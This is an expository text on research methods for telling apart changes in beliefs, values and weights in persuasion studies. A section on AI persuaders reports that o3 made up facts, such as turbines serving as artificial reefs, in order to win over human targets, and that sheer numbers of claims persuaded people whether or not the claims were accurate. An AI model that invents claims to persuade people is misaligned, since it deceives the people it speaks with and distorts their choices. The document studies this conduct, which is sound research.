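Researchers can try to change beliefs and values separately, rather than trying to tell the two changes apart after a debate. They write one message that contains only evidence and another that contains only a moral argument, then compare the people who read each. However, messages that change only one thing are surprisingly hard to write.

### Facts, values, both or neither

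Researchers usually use a two-by-two design, randomly assigning people to four groups. One group reads facts about the street closure, such as the results of an air-quality study. A second reads an argument about how much clean air matters, with no evidence about the closure. The third reads both texts, and the fourth reads neither. Groups that miss a text get an unrelated one instead, so that everyone reads about the same amount.

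Suppose that everyone starts out like the judge in the first section, and that both messages work perfectly. The facts raise the likelihood of cleaner air from 0.4 to 0.8, and the value argument raises its value from 5 to 10. Lost trade contributes −3 throughout. These are the average verdicts:

| | No value argument | Value argument |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 0.4 × 5 − 3 = −1 | 0.4 × 10 − 3 = +1 |
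| Facts | 0.8 × 5 − 3 = +1 | 0.8 × 10 − 3 = +5 |

The facts raise the verdict by 2 points without the value argument and by 4 points with it. The main effect of the facts is the average of the two, 3 points. The value argument also has a main effect of 3 points. The interaction is the difference between 4 and 2, which is how much more the facts raise the verdict when people have also read the value argument.

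The formula predicts this interaction even if the messages don't interfere with each other, because a rise in likelihood counts for more when the outcome is worth more. The interaction is the change in likelihood times the change in value, or 0.4 × 5 = 2.

Now suppose the value argument also makes people expect cleaner air. Those who read it without the facts raise their estimate of the likelihood to 0.7, while people who read the study still settle on 0.8.

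| | No value argument | Value argument |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | −1 | 0.7 × 10 − 3 = +4 |
| Facts | +1 | +5 |

The main effect of the facts falls to 1.5, the main effect of the value argument rises to 4.5, and the interaction becomes −1. The new value alone would have raised the verdict by 2 points, and the other 3 points depend on the new expectation. Someone who looked only at the main effects would miss this dependence and conclude that values matter three times as much as facts.

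A negative interaction is therefore a warning, though it can have other causes, such as a ceiling effect in the ratings. Like a difference between question orders, it takes a much larger sample to detect than a main effect. Researchers should ask about likelihoods and values in all four groups, and check that the facts changed only the likelihoods and the value argument changed only the values.

### Early attempts to change one component

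In 1956, Carlson tried to increase support for letting Black families move into white neighborhoods without changing anyone's values. According to Hollen's 1972 doctoral thesis, *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Carlson measured how important various values were to participants and how much they thought the policy would help or hinder each one. His messages then argued that the policy would promote four values they considered important. Three weeks later, participants thought the policy more helpful to those values and supported it more.

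We would expect this if the messages changed only beliefs, but another of Carlson's results suggests they did more. He also asked about five related issues, including the segregation of Jewish and Mexican residents and whether Jewish officers should command white soldiers. Attitudes changed on all five. He had predicted that the changes would be largest on the issues most similar to the original one, but they were not. An argument about housing gives people little reason to think better of Jewish officers. The messages may have made participants care more about equal treatment in general, or made them want to appear tolerant.

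The change in attitude may also have caused the change in beliefs. Rosenberg, one of the originators of the expectancy-value formula, used hypnosis to reverse people's feelings about an issue. The people he hypnotized then changed their beliefs about what it would lead to more than they changed their values.

If likelihoods and values multiply, an argument that a policy promotes some value should persuade people more when they care about that value. Homant (1970), in *Values, Attitudes, and Perceived Instrumentality*, tested this in three studies. In the first, before a referendum on a graduated income tax, he sent voters letters that linked the tax to a value they had ranked as either important or unimportant. The results from 163 voters showed no effect of any letter. In the second study, with 136 voters, the letters changed attitudes, but those that used important values worked no better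 than those that used unimportant ones.

Only the third study, with 78 college students, found the predicted difference. Students became more favorable to sliding-scale tuition when the message linked it to freedom, which they valued highly, than when it linked it to a comfortable life. Hollen points out that Homant never measured whether students' beliefs about the tuition plan had changed. The message about freedom may also have been the better argument.

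Lutz (1975), in *Changing Brand Attitudes through Modification of Cognitive Structure*, compared a strategy that tried to change what consumers believed about a brand's attributes with one that tried to change how much they valued those attributes. Lutz concluded that changing beliefs had considerable potential, but that changing values was a less certain strategy.

Chakravarti, Edell and colleagues (1978), in *Attitude Change or Attitude Formation?*, questioned whether Lutz had shown a change of attitude, since his participants may still have been forming their first opinion of the brand. If so, the comparison was also uneven, because people can easily revise a belief about a brand they have just met but have had years to decide how much they care about price or quality. Lutz's result is therefore weak evidence that values in general are harder to change than beliefs.

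It does show why researchers need to check that a value argument changes values. If the argument doesn't, the two-by-two design will make values look unimportant when the message was just weak. A later section describes how to avoid this by assigning people values to role-play.

### What people infer from a message

A message can change beliefs it doesn't target, as the health messages described earlier did. In a 1960 experiment that Hollen also describes, DiVesta and Merwin had people listen to one of two panel discussions recommending teaching as a career. One panel talked about opportunities for achievement, and the other about frequent vacations and freedom from competition. People who heard about the vacations came to think teaching would do less to satisfy a need for achievement, and the idea of teaching appealed to them less than before. They had apparently inferred something about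 the job from what the panel chose to praise.

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) analyzes this problem in general. Two versions of a message are information equivalent if they produce the same background beliefs and differ only in their effect on the belief that the researchers want to study. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the groups alike before they read anything, but they can still infer different things about the background while reading.

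Their main example concerns whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. They asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, telling half that it was a democracy and half that it was not. In the simplest version, the two groups differed on all ten background questions. Those who read about a democracy were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. If they opposed an attack, any of these beliefs could have been the reason.

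Dafoe and colleagues suggest that readers draw on what they know about the real world, where democracies tend to be richer. Researchers can therefore predict which other beliefs a message will change. Someone who learns that closing the main street would greatly reduce pollution may infer that the street is very busy, and that its shops therefore have many passing customers to lose. If she raises her estimate of the likelihood of cleaner air to 0.8, but also raises her estimate for lost trade from 0.6 to 0.8, her score will be 4 − 4 = 0 instead of +1, and the facts about air will seem half as persuasive as they were.

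Of the three remedies the study compared, telling people that the scenario was general, and not about any real country, made no difference. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength helped with those subjects and closely related ones, but people still drew different conclusions about religion, race and oil.

The third remedy, which worked best, was an embedded natural experiment. Everyone read about a fragile democracy whose president was shot by an army officer. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and the country remained a democracy. Since the difference depended on where a bullet landed, readers could infer little from it about the country's wealth or religion. All the designs led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

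For the street closure, the simplest remedy is to give every group the same fact sheet about current traffic, the shops' customers and the expected loss of trade. Another option is to build a natural experiment into the messages. The closed street could remain open to buses, and the air could improve only if the town's new electric buses arrive on time. A storm at sea would delay them in one version but not in the other. The judge can't infer anything from the storm about the shops or the council's competence. But electric buses are quieter, so the two versions would also differ in expected noise.

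Dafoe and colleagues had a similar problem, because readers might sympathize with a president who survives a shooting. They wrote another version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and the estimated effect of democracy was similar. Stating many background facts can make a scenario implausible, and fixing one fact can strengthen the inference to another. If researchers say the country is in the Middle East, for example, calling it a democracy becomes even stronger evidence that it is not mostly Muslim.

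Researchers can check whether a remedy worked by asking placebo questions, which are about something that the message should not affect but that readers might infer from it. Dafoe and colleagues asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, so that participants would not treat its wealth as a result of its democracy. Similarly, researchers could ask the judge what last year's pollution reading was and how many of the shops' customers now arrive by car. If people who read the value argument guess a higher reading than the control group, the argument probably implied something about the facts. But they may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their new value, as in Liu and Ditto's experiment on capital punishment, and the answers to a placebo question don't show which happened.

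### Changing an AI persuader's instructions

Researchers can easily test many kinds of message by changing the instructions they give an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that an AI instructed to provide facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one given a basic prompt. It also reports that, across 91,000 conversations, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion averaged 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect.

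Messages that make more claims do not necessarily leave people better informed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. People may have believed the false claims too, or they may have taken a long list of claims as a sign that the speaker knew the subject.

The content of the claims seems to matter too, since Costello and colleagues' AI became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate. But belief in a conspiracy theory is a factual belief. To measure how much facts contribute to policy attitudes, researchers could have the AI argue without factual evidence and see how much of its effect remains.

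In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared eight strategies for persuading British adults to sign real petitions, with about 1,000 people per strategy. The strategies included emotional appeals, concrete plans for acting, and information about the issue. Strategies from which people reported learning more also raised support for the petition more (r = 0.85), but reported learning had no clear relationship with signing it (r = −0.16). Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support, yet it raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

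Information may change attitudes by changing beliefs, but the evidence is too thin to conclude that behavior depends on something else. The correlation of −0.16 for behavior comes from only eight data points, one for each strategy, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.78 to 0.61. An earlier study in the same paper found a correlation of −0.15 across 15 conditions, which makes a strong positive relationship less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

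The correlation with attitudes is more secure, since the earlier study found 0.87. But it compares the average learning and average attitude change of each strategy, which may not reflect what happened in individuals. Here is an extreme, invented example, with 100 people per strategy:

| Strategy | People who learned something | People who changed their attitude | People who did both |
|---|---|---|---|
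| Emotional appeal | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Information | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The strategy that taught more people also persuaded more people, but nobody who learned anything changed their attitude. This could happen if people who followed the evidence found it unconvincing, while those who didn't follow it were impressed by the amount of it. The real pattern is probably much less extreme, but the correlation across strategies would look the same.

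As in the basic income experiment, reported learning is a doubtful measure of belief. Averages can also hide differences between people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did.

Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, they can better estimate the instructions' effects. In the earlier study, an instruction to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts. But the AI writes its own messages, and when told to give evidence, it may also sound more confident or add a moral appeal. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that people experienced each strategy as intended, for example that the emotional strategy scored highest on emotion. A strategy can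 pass this check while also affecting people in other ways. To show that changes in factual beliefs caused the change in support, researchers would need to read the conversations, ask participants about the facts that came up, and compare their answers with a control group's.

### Testing whether a change carries over

Researchers can't control what the speakers say in an unscripted debate, but they can use a transfer test, which checks whether a change in the judge's views carries over to other questions that share the same fact or the same value. If the judge has changed a factual belief, her answers should also change on other questions that depend on it, even if they involve different values. If she has changed a value, her answers should change on other questions that involve that value, even if the facts are different.

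For the street closure, researchers could ask about two other proposals before and after the debate:

- **Banning wood stoves.** The judge thinks there is a 0.5 chance that this would clean the air as much as closing the street might. The inconvenience contributes −3.5 to her score.
- **Putting off the cleaning of the town hall's front if the street closes.** This would save money, which she values at 3. But if the air stays dirty, the stone will suffer damage, which she values at −6.

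The judge's score for the stove ban depends on how much she values clean air, but not on whether she thinks closing the street would improve the air. The reverse is true of her score for putting off the cleaning. Before the debate, that score is 3 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.6. If the debate convinces her that the closure has a 0.8 probability of making the air cleaner, it rises to 3 − 0.2 × 6 = +1.8. If the debate instead doubles the value she places on clean air, her score for the stove ban rises from 0.5 × 5 − 3.5 = −1 to 0.5 × 10 − 3.5 = +1.5.

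| Proposal | Before | Only the belief changed | Only the value changed | Only the weight changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the main street | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ban wood stoves | −1 | −1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Put off the cleaning | −0.6 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The last column assumes that the new weight applies only to the decision about the street. A new belief that the researchers overlooked, such as an expectation of fewer road injuries, would produce the same pattern.

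The debate should not mention the other proposals, and researchers also need to ask judges about the facts behind those proposals. For example, a judge who learns that cars cause most of the pollution may conclude that stoves cause little of it, and lower her estimate for stoves from 0.5 to 0.3. Even if she now values clean air at 10, her score for the stove ban will be 0.3 × 10 − 3.5 = −0.5, so she will still oppose it and the test will barely detect the change in her values.

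Hollen's own experiment resembles a transfer test for values. He gave 176 students a short message about the importance of "a world of beauty", one of 18 values they had ranked a week earlier, while 143 others read about something else. The message moved beauty up by 3.3 places on average, compared with 0.1 in the control group. It mentioned none of the policies that Hollen asked about next. Even so, the students' attitudes changed significantly more than the control group's on three of the seven policies related to beauty, and on none of four unrelated ones. For example, agreement with banning cars from cities rose by 1.46 points on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with 0.76 in the control group.

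The policies that students thought would do most for beauty tended to gain the most support, as the formula predicts. But the procedure may have changed factual beliefs as well as values. After reading the message, students rated five statements, one of which said that the environment in large cities was already harming people's health, which is a factual claim and a reason to ban cars. Hollen couldn't check whether students' beliefs about what each policy would achieve had changed, because he asked about them only before the message. The message also quoted the inventor of the ranking task, who was disappointed that earlier students had ranked beauty so low, so participants may have guessed what answer he wanted.

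When people change a factual belief, they often adjust the conclusions that follow from it less than they should. The psychologist William McGuire persuaded people of one premise of an argument, for example that pollution was making the local beaches dangerous to swimmers. They also became more confident in a conclusion the message hadn't mentioned, such as that the city would ban swimming there, but by less than logic required. When Dillehay, Insko and Smith repeated the experiment, the effect on the conclusions had disappeared a week later.

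Changes in values may take longer to affect attitudes to specific issues. In a study by Milton Rokeach, the psychologist quoted in Hollen's message, students ranked equality higher soon after reading about inconsistencies in their values. Their attitudes to issues such as housing integration had not changed three weeks after the message, but had by the next test, at three months. So a judge's values may have changed even if her view of wood stoves is the same right after a debate.

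For these reasons, the numbers in the table are a poor benchmark for real people. Researchers can get a better one by asking the four groups in a two-by-two experiment the same questions about stoves and the town hall. The answers will show how far a factual message and a value argument each carry over in practice, and researchers can compare both results with the answers of people who heard the debate. A later section describes a debate experiment that included a test on related subtopics.

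## Calculating how much of the shift each change explains

Suppose researchers know from questionnaires exactly how a judge's beliefs and values changed during a debate, and want to calculate how much of the change in her verdict came from each. The arithmetic is easy, but it has no unique answer if both changed.

### Splitting a shift between two changes

In the street example, suppose the debate raises the likelihood of cleaner air from 0.4 to 0.8 and its value from 5 to 10. As in the two-by-two design, the judge's score rises by 6 points. Each change alone would have added 2 points, and the interaction between them adds the remaining 2.

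One way to divide up the 6 points is to put the changes into the formula one at a time:

| Order | Credit to the belief | Credit to the value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief first | (0.8 − 0.4) × 5 = 2 | 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4 |
| Value first | (0.8 − 0.4) × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

The extra 2 points go to whichever change the researchers enter second, because that change is multiplied by a number that has already doubled. Averaging over both orders gives 3 points each. Multiplying each change by the average level of the other quantity gives the same result more quickly: 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 for the belief and 5 × 0.6 = 3 for the value. If a weight changed too, there would be six orders to average. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the profits of a joint venture among the partners.

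The average treats beliefs and values alike, and its parts add up to the whole shift. But it is only a convention, and nothing about the judge makes 3 a more accurate answer than 2 or 4. Similarly, a farmer who doubles both the length and the width of a field can't say how much of the extra land is due to the length. Knowing that the debater changed the judge's belief first and her value second wouldn't help. Her score would have risen by 2 and then by 4, but the second rise would have been only 2 without the earlier change in belief.

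If the formula is right, questions about what would have happened otherwise have definite answers. If only the belief had changed, the score would have risen by 2. If everything except the belief had changed, the score would have ended up 4 points lower than it did. The second number is the useful one if the air-quality study turns out to contain an error. For a yes-or-no verdict, either change alone would have switched the judge to supporting the closure, so neither was necessary. Reporting that each change "explains half" of the shift would hide this.

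The split also doesn't show what caused the changes. The speech about the town's duty to its children raised the judge's value from 5 to 6 and, without offering any evidence, her likelihood from 0.4 to 0.7. Her score rose by 2.2 points. The averaging rule attributes 0.3 × 5.5 = 1.65 points to the belief and 1 × 0.55 = 0.55 to the value. It therefore attributes three-quarters of the shift to the belief, although the belief changed only because the value did.

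The answer also depends on where the value scale has its zero. Suppose somebody recodes a −10 to +10 scale as 0 to 20, which is common in survey data. In the original example, the value of cleaner air now goes from 15 to 20, and its product with the likelihood rises from 6 to 16. The change in belief now accounts for 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 of those 10 points, or 70% instead of half, although the judge gave the same answers. Researchers should reserve zero for outcomes that the judge considers neither good nor bad.

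When a study has many judges, researchers should split each judge's shift separately and then average the parts, because working from average likelihoods and values would leave out the covariance between them. They should also subtract the control group's average parts to remove changes that would have happened without the debate.

### Estimating the weights

So far, the judge has followed the formula exactly. Real people give some considerations more weight than others, and they also respond to things that nobody asked them about. Researchers can estimate the weights by writing down a formula for how people decide and finding the weights that make their observed choices most probable, a method economists call structural estimation.

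*How Do Voters Respond to Information?* (Kendall, Nannicini and Trebbi, working paper 2013, journal article 2015) used this method during a mayoral election in Arezzo, Italy. The incumbent's campaign sent voters in different parts of the city a message about his competence, his ideology, both, or neither. The researchers asked voters what they believed about both candidates before and after the messages. When delivered by both mail and phone, the competence message raised his official vote share by 4.1 percentage points. The ideology message also changed beliefs but had much less effect on votes.

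The estimated weights on competence and ideology were roughly equal, so indifference to ideology probably doesn't explain the result. A likelier explanation is that everyone prefers a competent mayor, whereas learning where a mayor stands attracts some voters and puts off others. Because the model assumed the messages didn't change the weights, it couldn't show whether the campaign had made voters care more about competence.

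### Campaign promises in the Philippines

Cruz, Keefer and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Making policies matter*. They studied the 2016 mayoral elections in seven Philippine municipalities, where candidates usually compete by buying votes and doing favors rather than by announcing policies. Candidates said how they would divide the local development budget among ten sectors, such as health and education, by placing 20 tokens on a worksheet. Volunteers then took flyers showing these promises to households in 104 randomly chosen villages, and another 54 villages were the control group. In 50 of the 104 villages, households also received the promises candidates had made in 2013.

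After the election, interviewers surveyed 3,476 voters. Each voter used tokens to show their ideal budget, then to show what they expected each candidate to do. They also said how certain they were and which candidate they associated with honesty and five other qualities, and they used a secret ballot to report whom they had voted for.

The model gives each voter a utility for each candidate. With the symbols for the variables replaced by words, it is

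U = α × tie + γ × qualities − ω × distance^ζ + chance

Here "tie" is a family or personal connection to the candidate, which stands in for the favors a voter might expect. Each of the six qualities has its own γ. "Distance" is how far the candidate's spending would be from the voter's ideal budget, and the exponent ζ determines how quickly dissatisfaction grows with distance. "Chance" covers everything the researchers didn't measure. Since voters don't know what a mayor will do, the model averages over the budgets they consider possible.

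The model therefore contains all three quantities that a persuasion researcher wants to separate. The budget a voter expects from a candidate is a factual belief, the voter's ideal budget expresses their values, and ω is the weight they give to spending when they vote.

Researchers can't separate ω from the distance using votes alone, just as they can't separate values from likelihoods using verdicts alone. But here they asked voters about both budgets, so they could calculate the distance and estimate ω from how closely votes followed it. In effect, they compared voters who had the same ideals and expectations, some of whom had received a flyer. If the recipients' votes followed the distance more closely, their ω must be higher.

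These are the estimated weights, with standard errors in brackets:

| Weight on | Voters in flyer villages | Control voters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans (ω) | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.12 (0.28) |
| Personal ties (α) | 0.28 (0.11) | 0.54 (0.15) |

In the paper's text, ω rises from 0.71 to 0.99, but 0.71 is the estimate for both groups combined. The difference between the groups is 0.87, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.1 to 1.6. The flyers therefore seem to have increased the weight voters gave to policy, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

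The evidence that any weights changed is also close to the usual threshold for significance. Cruz and colleagues report that this model fits significantly better than one that gives both groups the same weights (p = 0.04). They count seven extra weights, but their table lists eight: one for policy, one for ties and six for the candidates' qualities. With eight, p would be about 0.06.

Even with the flyer group's ω, the higher of the two weights, a voter's decision depends mostly on things other than the candidates' budgets. Suppose a voter sees two candidates as equal except in their budgets. She is sure that one would move one token from her ideal budget to another sector and that the other would move six. A rough calculation from the estimates suggests she would vote for the closer candidate 56% of the time with the flyer group's ω and 51% of the time with the control group's.

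Voters in the flyer villages were also more certain about what the candidates would do, and their expectations were slightly closer to the actual promises. The published article, *Making policies matter* (2024), concludes, as the working paper did, that the flyers both made policy more salient and changed what voters believed.

Cruz and colleagues also used the model to estimate how control voters would have voted if they had given policy as much weight as the flyer group did but kept their own beliefs. The incumbents' vote shares would hardly have changed. They explain that control voters knew so little about the candidates' plans that they saw no real difference between them. But a vote share can also stay the same because equal numbers of voters switch in each direction, so the change in weight could have affected individual votes more than the result.

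### Had voters changed their ideals?

A flyer might also change what voters want. A voter who likes the incumbent could read that he plans to spend heavily on health and decide that heavy health spending is best. The distance between the voter and the incumbent would shrink, and the researchers would mistake a change in values for a change in beliefs or weights.

Cruz and colleagues couldn't compare voters' ideals before and after the flyers because they had no earlier survey. Instead, they looked for signs that voters had copied their candidate. Normally, farmers want more spending on agriculture, and parents of young children want more on health and education. If many voters had adopted a candidate's budget, these patterns would have been weaker in the flyer villages, but they were not. Voters in those villages also weren't closer to the incumbent's expected policies, even where he was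 especially popular. They weren't closer to the challenger where the challenger was strong, or to whichever candidate they had voted for.

These checks make large-scale copying unlikely, but they are less useful for ruling out small changes, since a real difference may not be statistically significant. As with other budget questions, the answers also depend partly on what people think the money would buy.

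The larger doubt is about the control group's low weight. Many control voters had probably never thought about how the candidates would divide the budget, so their answers may have been little more than guesses. Such guesses can't predict votes well, so the estimated ω would be near zero even if these voters cared about policy as much as anyone. If the flyers replaced guesses with real expectations, the estimated ω would rise, and a change in beliefs would look like a change in weights.

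The model is designed to allow for this by using how certain voters said they were. But in the fitted version, even voters who called themselves uncertain give their best guess a probability of at least 97%, so the model hardly discounts those guesses. Cruz and colleagues also re-estimated the model with the control group's ω fixed at zero, in case control voters had no real beliefs about policy. The flyer group's weight was still 0.99. This shows that bad answers from the control group weren't distorting that number, but it doesn't show what weight control voters would have given to plans they knew about.

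The survey's timing is also a problem, because people who have already voted for a candidate may assume that he shares their priorities. That would make policy seem more important to their choice than it was. Asking about expectations shortly before the election would reduce this bias.

The model's predictions are also fairly poor. It correctly predicted 76% of individual votes in Burgos and 61% in Lidlidda, whereas guessing that everyone voted for the incumbent would have been right about 84% and 73% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the guess uses information about local popularity that the model lacks. Still, the formula left out something important to these voters, and if that was related to policy, the estimated weights could be wrong.

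Instead of estimating a weight, an experiment can try to change only the weight. *The Impact of Communication Messages on Student Performance in São Paulo, Brazil*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty, describes weekly text messages to the parents of ninth graders. The messages greatly improved attendance, test scores and promotion rates, mainly by making parents more aware of why it matters to monitor their children. But *Are the Effects of Informational Interventions Driven by Salience?* (Bettinger, Cunha and colleagues, 2021) reports that parents who received either information or salience messages also became better at judging how their children's grades had changed. Apparently, once parents were thinking about a subject, they looked for information about it. A debater who makes a judge think about air quality could have the same effect if the judge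 can look up pollution figures before giving a verdict.

### A persuasion game with a benchmark

Researchers can also estimate the effect of information without estimating any weights, by working out what someone with fixed values would have decided after hearing the same facts. If the real person decides differently, something other than those facts must be responsible. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made this calculation in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, for a game they designed to test whether AI models can plan around another person's knowledge and desires.

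In each game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things. In a game about AI policy, these are the safety and control of language models, how fast companies develop them, and public trust. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five at the start.

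Moore and colleagues chose the numbers so that persuaders had to be selective. At first, the target prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want, say C. Two particular facts would make the target choose A, the persuader's favorite, but a target who learned everything would choose B. In one game, the persuader could win by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C reduces safety, which the target dislikes. The persuader would lose by also revealing that B increases both speed and trust. A persuader who revealed six facts at random would win about 7.5% of the time, and one who revealed more or fewer at random would win less often.

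Moore and colleagues used three kinds of target. The first was a bot that followed fixed rules. It added up the effects it knew about, counting each as plus one, zero or minus one according to its assigned values, and chose the option with the highest total. It answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The second was a person whom they assigned a set of values and paid for choosing well by those values. The third was a person with their own values, which they measured in a survey beforehand.

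The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. In some games they could see what the target knew and liked, and in others they had to find out. These are the shares of games they won:

| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown | People, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
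| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was good at choosing facts when it could see the target's values, but very bad at finding out what those values were. It revealed more facts and asked fewer questions than human persuaders did. The same approach worked much better on people, who often volunteered what they wanted.

Moore and colleagues calculated the benchmark by working out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts that came up in each conversation with a person, using that person's assigned or surveyed values. The next table combines games where the target's mind was hidden with games where it was shown. The benchmarks for assigned values follow from the paper's reported success rates and gaps.

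| Persuader | Target's values | Actual success | Benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Assigned | 58% | 9% | 49 points |
| o3 | Own | 66% | 12% | 54 points |
| People | Assigned | 35% | 1% | 34 points |
| People | Own | 45% | 4% | 41 points |

When people had their own values, o3 succeeded in 66% of games, although the disclosed facts would have persuaded the bot in only 12%. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuaders were probably changing what targets wanted as well as what they knew, by changing how much weight targets gave to the three attributes.

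### Did the targets' values really change?

The games with assigned values are the best test of this interpretation. Targets in these games were told what to value and could earn money by following those instructions, so a persuader had little chance of changing their values. Yet the gap was 49 points for o3 and 34 for human persuaders. Letting people use their own values increased the gap by only 5 points for o3 and 7 for human persuaders.

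Even those small increases could be due to chance. If we treat the games as independent, the 95% intervals are roughly −14 to +24 points for o3 and −6 to +20 points for human persuaders. The intervals should probably be wider, because most people played several games. Persuaders may have changed some targets' values, but most of the gap must come from something else.

Ties are one reason people and the bot chose differently. When two proposals had equal totals, the bot kept its earlier choice. Human targets had no such instruction, and a target who sees nothing to lose may well agree to the proposal the other player keeps recommending. In the games with assigned values, people and the bot made different choices 39% of the time. In about half of those cases, the choices were equally good given the disclosed facts. In the other half, the person's choice was better by their assigned values once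 all nine effects were counted. People almost never made a worse choice than the bot, which is evidence against the idea that persuaders had talked them out of their values.

The benchmark also leaves out some of the information that targets received. Another AI model read the conversations and recorded which messages disclosed facts. A person checked 74 messages and found that the model had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed facts. Some of the missed facts would have helped a rival proposal, but persuaders mostly mention facts that help their own, so the benchmark is probably too low.

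A more serious omission is the claims that o3 made up. The bot had no way to take them into account, so their effect became part of the gap. In a game about ocean energy, the official facts covered only whether each proposal raised or lowered energy production, the health of marine ecosystems and the income of coastal communities. When a target asked how the turbines would help marine life, o3 replied that they would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of the revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. A target who believed this had changed a factual belief and had a good reason to choose the proposal.

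Moore and colleagues cite an example of o3 apparently trying to change a target's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. But that argument is also a claim about the world. Someone who wants safe AI and accepts the claim will want fewer controls, while still caring just as much about safety.

For people with their own values, the survey adds another source of error. Participants said whether they wanted each attribute to increase or decrease, and whether by a lot or a little, but the benchmark ignored the amount. Suppose a target wants much more safety and slightly more speed, and learns that proposal A would increase safety but slow development. By the bot's count, the effects cancel out (1 − 1 = 0). If "a lot" counts double, the total is 2 − 1 = +1, and the target has a reason to choose A. The benchmark would record this target as someone the facts couldn't have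 persuaded, even though their values never changed.

There is good evidence that the benchmark often misjudged what people wanted. Each target chose a proposal before any messages were sent, and Moore and colleagues dropped the game if that choice didn't fit the target's assigned or surveyed values. They dropped 182 of the 366 completed games with assigned values, and 224 of the 370 in which people used their own. In the games between o3 and people using their own values, they kept only 41 of 166 (25%), while a random choice among the three proposals would fit about a third of the time.

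Dropping these games removes the most obvious mismatches, but some of the remaining first choices must have fit by luck. The benchmark still uses the wrong values for those targets, so it will often fail to predict what they do after hearing new facts. Moore and colleagues also kept 51% of the games in which people with their own values faced a human persuader, twice the share they kept for o3. The persuader can't have caused this difference, because targets made their first choice before the conversation. The targets in the two groups may therefore have differed from the start, which makes it harder to compare o3's gap with that of human persuaders.

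The paper's main finding, that o3 persuaded people well without being good at working out what they knew and wanted, doesn't depend on the benchmark. When o3 could see what the target knew and wanted, its advantage over human persuaders remained significant after Moore and colleagues put the dropped games back in.

Researchers could learn much more from the same game by asking targets afterwards what they now valued and what they now believed each proposal would do. They could then calculate the bot's choice for each target with the new beliefs and old values, with the old beliefs and new values, and with both new. Comparing the results would show how much each change could explain. Choices that neither change explained might reflect weights, ties or politeness. The bot would need the full range of survey answers, a tie-breaking rule that people follow, and a way to count claims that were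 not among the original nine facts.

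## Mediation analysis and its assumptions

Most researchers who want to know why a message worked use a simpler method than a voting model or a persuasion game. They run an ordinary experiment, measure the attitude and a possible mediator, and estimate how much of the message's effect passed through the mediator. A mediator is a variable that the message changes and that in turn changes the attitude, such as the belief that closing the main street would clean the air. If that belief accounts for only part of the effect, the rest is not necessarily due to a change in values.

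This is called mediation analysis. John Bullock and Donald Green, in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021), note that nearly every issue of the leading journals in social and personality psychology contains one. Political scientists are warier of it. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, reviewed 487 empirical articles from three leading journals and found that 161 tested an explanation for an effect, but only 16 of those used formal mediation analysis.

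### Two regressions

Suppose researchers give a random half of the judges an article in favor of the closure. Afterwards, everyone rates the chance of cleaner air from 0 to 10 and their support for the closure from 0 to 10. The article raises both averages by 2 points. The researchers then fit two regressions:

belief = a₀ + a × article

support = c₀ + c × article + b × belief

Here "article" is 1 for people who read it and 0 for everyone else. The first regression gives a = 2, the article's effect on the belief. The second gives b, how much higher support is for each extra point of belief among people who read the same thing. The indirect effect, which passes through the belief, is a × b. The direct effect, c, is the rest of the article's effect on support. If b is 0.3, the indirect effect is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the direct effect is 1.4, for a total of 2.

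In the expectancy-value formula, b corresponds to the value of cleaner air. An article that raises this value should therefore also raise b among its readers, but the second regression has a single b for everyone. Researchers can let b differ between the two groups, but they then get two indirect effects, one for each b. Similarly, the split of the judge's score depended on which change came first.

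### What the framing studies found

Political scientists have used mediation analysis to ask whether framing changes people's beliefs or the weight they give them. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997), in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, argued that persuasion, as researchers traditionally understood it, works by changing beliefs, whereas framing makes some considerations seem more important than others. Nelson and Oxley (1999) compared the two routes and found support for changes in importance, without ruling out changes in the content of beliefs.

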